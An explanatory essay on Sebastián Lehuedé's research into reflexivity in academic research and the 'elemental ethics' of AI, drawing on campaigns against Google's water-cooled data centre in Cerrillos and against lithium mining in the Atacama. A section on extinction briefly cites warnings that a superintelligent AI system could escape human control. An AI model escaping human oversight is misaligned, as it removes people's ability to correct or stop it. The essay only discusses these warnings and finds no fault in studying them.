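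He found the pattern at several stages of his own project. For example, he had planned to treat the Lickan Antay interviews as background, even though his theory drew heavily on Indigenous thought. He compares this to a mining company that considers local people after it has designed the mine. The activists then told him that astronomy was not one of their main concerns and that they were more worried about lithium. He began to wonder whether he was studying data mainly because universities in the North were interested in it.

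The benefits were unequal too. LSE could add the thesis to its online collection and use it to support its image as a university that would "Shape the world", the slogan of its 2019 strategy. The Council of Atacameño Peoples keeps an archive of research, but a long thesis in academic English, on a subject that was not its priority, was unlikely to help the council much. The activists did learn from the exchange about plans they had not known of, including the Data Observatory and Amazon's part in it.

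*Reflexivity* is a researcher's examination of how their own position and methods shape the research and its effects. Social scientists often practise it by describing their class, race or gender. Lehuedé does this as well: he has no known Indigenous ancestry, and reports that some Lickan Antay people would call him "Chilean". But he thinks researchers also have to follow the money and prestige, which Rivera Cusicanqui calls the "political economy of knowledge". In practice, he asks them to do the following:

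- Identify everyone affected by the data at the start, and treat them as sources of ideas about it.
- Find out whether data is the problem that matters most to them, or mainly to the researcher's university.
- Consider who will be able to use the results, especially when a project involves both the North and the South.

He also recommends participatory action research, in which participants help set the questions, methods and outcomes. He warns that it can make researchers impatient to act. When a colleague at a conference said that reflexivity was needed to "move forward" quickly, Lehuedé replied in the article that reflexivity might require moving backwards.

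He admits that none of this would end the inequality between universities in the North and communities in the South. He also partly accepts the scholar Daphne Patai's objection that reflexivity is a habit of privileged academics and may not improve their research. He replies that researchers who skip reflexivity won't notice what they are taking.

Another difficulty is that his definition of critical extraction depends on ignoring the struggle behind an idea, yet he devoted a whole chapter of his thesis to the Lickan Antay's views and disputes. His strongest evidence against himself is the unequal benefit, which would remain even if he had fully acknowledged every source. The article also does not establish whether the activists felt exploited. He met local communities again in San Pedro in 2022 but could not report those conversations because he lacked consent. He did, however, act on one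 of their concerns by making lithium part of his next project.

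## Elemental ethics: water, lithium and AI

Lehuedé's current project, AI's Nature, connects AI with environmental justice, the question of who suffers environmental damage and who has a say over it. The project grew out of his fieldwork in Latin America in 2022. That year he also co-organised Data Territories, a bilingual series of talks where researchers met people campaigning against data centres around the world. The Alan Turing Institute funded the series, according to CGHR.

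One of the groups he met was MOSACAT, a residents' movement in Cerrillos, a working-class district of Santiago. Its members invited him to a march for World Water Day in March 2022. He told The Good Robot that he wondered what he was doing there, since his academic training had never dealt with water. In April he held a public workshop with MOSACAT, "Data and Extractivisms", and turned to the Council of Atacameño Peoples' campaign against lithium extraction. Both groups talked about water but not much about AI.

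### What elemental ethics means

*An elemental ethics for artificial intelligence* (Lehuedé, 2024) presents what Lehuedé learned from the two groups. It appeared online in 2024 and in print in 2025. He uses the term *elemental ethics* for an ethics he finds among activists who judge AI by its effects on elements such as water.

He takes his interest in elements from environmental philosophy. The philosopher David Macauley recommends thinking about water, air, fire and earth because people deal with them every day, whereas "nature" is vast and abstract. Lehuedé adds that an element can be different things to different people. Water may be a coolant to the operator of a data centre, but it is sacred to the Lickan Antay. A dispute over water can therefore be about what water is as well as who gets it, much like the dispute over the mountain in his work on astronomy.

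He gathered his evidence in March and April 2022. He interviewed three MOSACAT members together and, for the lithium case, a former leader of the Council, a member of its research team and a schoolteacher. He also studied posters, Facebook posts and a video of the Council at the 2019 UN climate conference in Madrid. The interviewees had agreed to be named, but he used pseudonyms because far-right groups hostile to environmental and Indigenous rights were gaining power in Chile.

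He chose water as the central theme before he analysed the material in detail. The study is therefore useful for showing the different ways people talked about water, but it can't show how much water mattered to them compared with other concerns, such as jobs.

### Google's data centre in Cerrillos

Computers in a data centre give off a lot of heat, so operators cool them with circulating water or electric air conditioning. Under Google's original design, the Cerrillos data centre would have pumped 169 litres of groundwater per second. Members of MOSACAT, a group formed in 2019 and made up mostly of women, found this figure in the company's environmental report although they had no technical expertise.

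Many people liked the project, and younger residents in particular were proud that Google had chosen Cerrillos. Chile's right-wing president supported it, and the socialist mayor did not oppose it at first. MOSACAT handed out leaflets at street markets, collected signatures and met Google's representatives. It also got a question about the data centre into a non-binding local referendum, in which 49% of residents rejected the project and 38% approved it.

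The activists chose to campaign on water rather than privacy. One of them told Lehuedé that talk of digital rights sounded to neighbours like "seeing ghosts where there are none", but that anyone could imagine being unable to flush the toilet. He calls this choice *elemental framing*. MOSACAT also demanded a study of how much groundwater the area had. The municipality, its water company and Google did not provide one, and Lehuedé suspects that the AI industry benefits from such gaps in knowledge, which he calls *elemental ignorance*.

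A MOSACAT poster wrongly claimed that Google would use a year of the residents' water in a single day, and Lehuedé repeats the claim. At 169 litres per second, the data centre would have taken about 14.6 million litres a day. That is about 180 litres for each of Cerrillos's 80,000 or so residents, which is close to what a city resident uses in a day. The data centre would still have roughly doubled the district's water use during a drought, which would have been a serious matter.

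Google received its environmental permit in February 2020, and the municipality and a group of residents challenged it. According to Roa Núñez (2026), in *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones*, Google then proposed cooling the computers with air, and the municipality and 13 residents dropped their claims, but one resident continued the case. In February 2024 an environmental court partly annulled the permit, and Reuters' *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024) reported that Google would have to take climate change into account. That September Google abandoned the original design.

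The project came back in June 2026. According to OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026), the new version will cost $200 million and have 63 air coolers that use no water. It will also have 44 diesel generators for backup power and store about 696 tonnes of diesel. On 16 October 2026 Chile's Environmental Assessment Service decided that the project did not need an environmental assessment, as BioBioChile's *SEA resuelve que Google no debe pasar por evaluación ambiental* (2026) also reported.

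A decree published in January 2026 made this possible. It raised the amount of diesel a company can store without an assessment from 80 to 1,000 tonnes. High-voltage power lines now need an assessment only if they are longer than two kilometres, and Google's will be 400 metres long.

In August 2026 MOSACAT and other organisations asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to demand an explanation from Chile. According to Roa Núñez, they argued in their letter that the government had tailored the rules to data centres, which store fuel but don't produce it. The decree raised the limits for storage and left the limits for production unchanged. The organisations also objected to the procedure for confirming that a project needs no assessment, because the authority relies only on the company's information and the public has no part in it.

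MOSACAT took its case to the environment commission of Santiago's regional council in November 2026. Its objections now included noise, local warming, electricity use and the risk of diesel reaching the aquifer, according to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026). The group asked the regional government to pay for an independent study.

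The residents achieved a lot by getting Google, before it had built anything, to drop a design that would have taken millions of litres of water a day. But their focus on water had a drawback, because Google could meet the main objection by changing the cooling system. Air cooling usually needs more electricity, and the remaining problems are harder to explain in a campaign. Elemental ethics could cover them, since Lehuedé includes air and fire among the elements, but he works out the idea only for water.

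### Lithium in the Atacama Desert

In the Atacama Salt Flat, companies pump salty groundwater to the surface and leave it to evaporate in ponds, which concentrates the lithium. The state permits two companies to do this, the part-Chinese SQM and the US company Albemarle. The Council of Atacameño Peoples represents 18 nearby communities.

People can't drink this water, but local ecosystems depend on it. Lehuedé reports fewer flamingos and algarrobo trees, and a loss of microbial life. The Council's researcher put the amount at almost 2,000 litres per second and said locals speak of "water mining". Lehuedé also gives a figure of 4,100 litres per second for mineral extraction in the salt flat, about 24 times what Google planned to pump in Cerrillos.

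The activists objected to the harm to their relationship with water as well as to the amount used. The former leader described water as the veins of Mother Earth. Each year whole villages spend two or three days on the *limpia de canales*, cleaning the channels that bring water from the mountains and performing rituals for the water. The teacher doubted that she could be the same person anywhere else, because her ceremonies belong to these particular mountains and channels. Lehuedé calls the damage to such ties *elemental disruption*.

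They also saw an injustice in who bears the harm of the shift to clean energy. Rechargeable batteries help other countries give up fossil fuels, but the aquifers under the salt flat may take a century or more to recover. A German government delegation told the Council it wanted a sustainable supply of lithium. The Council's researcher replied, in effect, that the main problem was water, for which nobody had a solution.

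The communities are divided over monitoring the water. Some elders see no point in it because they want the ponds closed, and they think measuring the damage means accepting the companies' way of managing nature. The researcher, who grew up in one of the communities and trained as an engineer, wants data that the Council can use to hold the companies to account.

The Council has achieved less than MOSACAT. In 2019 an environmental court acknowledged "scientific uncertainty" about how much water the area has, which supported the Council's demand for better information. But when Lehuedé wrote, there was still no overall study, and extraction continued. The former leader compared the salt flat to a sick person no doctor has examined.

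### The argument

Lehuedé's argument has five steps:

1. AI depends on data centres, devices and minerals, so taking water is part of the AI industry's business, even when another company does it.
2. Water matters in different ways in different places.
3. The harm therefore includes damage to people's ways of life as well as the litres used or the carbon emitted.
4. People who live with this harm understand things about it that distant experts miss, but discussions of AI ethics rarely include them.
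5. Nobody should therefore call an AI system ethical or sustainable while its supply of resources disrupts these communities' relationship with the elements.

This is why he finds carbon accounting too narrow. If a company moves its computers to a desert with plenty of solar power, its reported emissions fall even if the new building dries up a village's spring. Counting water as well would help, but he objects in *The Good Robot* that a litre in England is not the same as a litre in the desert. He still wants the measurements. CGHR's *Elemental Ethics for AI*, an account of a talk he gave in October 2023, likewise presents his approach as an expansion of "counting carbon".

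He also objects to adding up benefits and harms across the world, because that calculation can justify draining one community's land if millions of people elsewhere gain a little. He prefers care ethics, in which a company's duties depend on its place in the AI value chain, which runs from mining to electronic waste. He asks designers to consider the communities that supply an AI system as well as its users, teachers to cover water and minerals in lessons about AI, and regulators to involve the people affected, but he does not ask anyone to stop developing AI.

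The last step is the hardest to apply. Almost every industry disrupts someone's relationship with water or land, and Lehuedé criticises rules that allow pollution up to a fixed limit. Without a limit, a regulator needs another way to decide how much disruption is too much, or what to do when elders and engineers in the same community disagree. Under care ethics, companies should pay attention to these relationships, but that doesn't settle either question.

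### How much lithium and water AI uses

The link between lithium and AI is weak. Lehuedé acknowledges that electric vehicles account for most of the demand for lithium. He replies that phones and smart speakers run on lithium batteries, and that these devices collect data for training AI and let people use AI. This is true, but people would still buy phones even if AI did not exist, and he does not estimate how much of the demand AI causes.

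Ana Valdivia, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, disagrees with him more directly in *The supply chain capitalism of AI* (2024). She traces the chips that train AI models from mines to factories to electronic waste. She finds that the chips consist mainly of silicon and copper, with smaller amounts of metals such as tantalum and tungsten, and notes that lithium is not a key element in AI's supply chain. On her account, a study of Chile's copper mines might have been more relevant to AI. The lithium case is more relevant to the harms of batteries and electric cars.

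The water used in data centres is more closely connected to AI. Belaich (2026), in *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile*, counts 36 data centres operating in Chile and another 34 planned, mostly on the outskirts of Santiago. Farming uses far more of the country's water than data centres do. Lehuedé cites an estimate that AI worldwide could account for 4.1 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water use by 2027, but he gives no total for Chile's data centres.

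He can reply that national totals hide local shortages. The court's reasoning supports him, because the court was concerned with one aquifer that supplies much of Santiago and is vulnerable to long droughts. But he would need local figures to make this argument, and nobody has measured how much water lies under Cerrillos. The new design also removes most of the problem there, at least for cooling.

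Valdivia met similar difficulties in Querétaro, a Mexican state with 10 data centres and 18 more planned when she did her fieldwork in 2023. An aqueduct carries almost 50 million cubic metres of water a year from the mountains of Maconí, an Indigenous and rural community, to the city and its industrial parks. People from Maconí, who walk for hours to fetch water, marched for five days to the city with signs saying this was looting, not drought. MOSACAT used almost the same slogan in Santiago.

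Valdivia could not find out how much water the data centres used, and she learned on her visits that some had nothing to do with AI. The aqueduct also serves households and other industries, so her case shows a conflict over industrial water use more clearly than one over AI. Her approach is better for finding out which companies and materials AI depends on, while Lehuedé's explains more about what people lose when the water is gone.

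### Whether the activists speak for their communities

Lehuedé says that other members of the communities may not share the activists' views. The referendum in Cerrillos confirms this, since more than a third of residents approved of the project. In the Atacama he relied on three interviews, and the teacher he interviewed had already voiced critical views.

He could reply that he wanted to learn from the activists' ideas, not to measure public opinion. An argument can be sound even if only a minority accepts it. But he also describes how the Lickan Antay as a people relate to water, and for that he needs more evidence than three interviews. The published research he cites on the channel-cleaning rituals gives that description some support.

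It is also unclear how far MOSACAT shares the ethics he describes. He interprets a campaign picture of a "water woman" and the slogan "Free up the water" as signs that the activists regard water as an agent with needs of its own. Yet they had told him that they chose water because it would impress their neighbours, so the picture may just have been good campaigning. His interpretation has much stronger support in the Atacama, where people hold ceremonies for water.

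### AI and human extinction

The Council's former leader told the 2019 climate conference that mining had brought his people "close to extinction". Researchers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already warned that AI could cause human extinction, for example if a system more intelligent than people escaped human control. These warnings became much more prominent a few years after the conference. Lehuedé thinks they distract from communities that already face concrete dangers. He attributes the warnings' influence partly to lobbying by organisations with ties to the AI industry, and asks whose survival counts in the debate.

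Lehuedé is right that the debate has largely left out people like the Lickan Antay. It is less clear that concern about extinction competes with concern about water in the Atacama. He offers no evidence that governments would have done more about the water if they had heard less about extinction. People can worry about both, and some measures, such as independent checks on AI companies, could help with both.

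Calling the extinction scenarios hypothetical is also a weak reason to set them aside. The effect of climate change on Santiago's aquifer was a forecast too, and the court decided the authorities should have considered it. Lehuedé praises activists for acting before the damage becomes irreversible, and someone worried about human extinction could make the same case for acting early.

The word "extinction" also means different things here. The Lickan Antay activists fear losing their water, and with it their way of life, while the AI researchers fear the death of everyone, including the Lickan Antay. Lehuedé's question about whose experience counts is a good one even for readers who take the researchers' fear seriously, because a small group of experts may overlook harms they will never suffer.

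### Current work

AI's Nature also includes a case in Colombia, where Lehuedé has worked with people in a conservation initiative that uses AI. The selected publications on his King's College London profile don't yet include a study of the case. It could be a useful test of his ideas because the people involved are working with AI, whereas those in Chile were resisting its supply chain. He told The Good Robot in December 2024 that good technology is possible if it respects the different ways people relate to their land.

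He is a member of the Just Cloud Network, which MOSACAT started for communities, activists, academics and journalists concerned about data centres. King's supported the network with a grant from an Arts and Humanities Research Council fund. This partly meets his own demand that research should benefit the people it draws on. Belaich reports that the residents' court victory has become an example for communities in other countries. Rüsberg's interview with MOSACAT for an Indian magazine, *We saw a state apparatus completely subordinated to corporate interests*, presents Cerrillos as a warning for India, which is also building data centres quickly.

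Lehuedé co-leads Digital X Climates, a network at King's that studies digital infrastructure and the changing climate. His short story "Minerals" appears in *Predictions*, a 2026 collection that ranges from speculative ethnography to "apocalyptic testimony". The collection's editors include Mél Hogan. Lehuedé's work on elemental ethics had drawn on Hogan's research on opposition to a US intelligence data centre in Utah.
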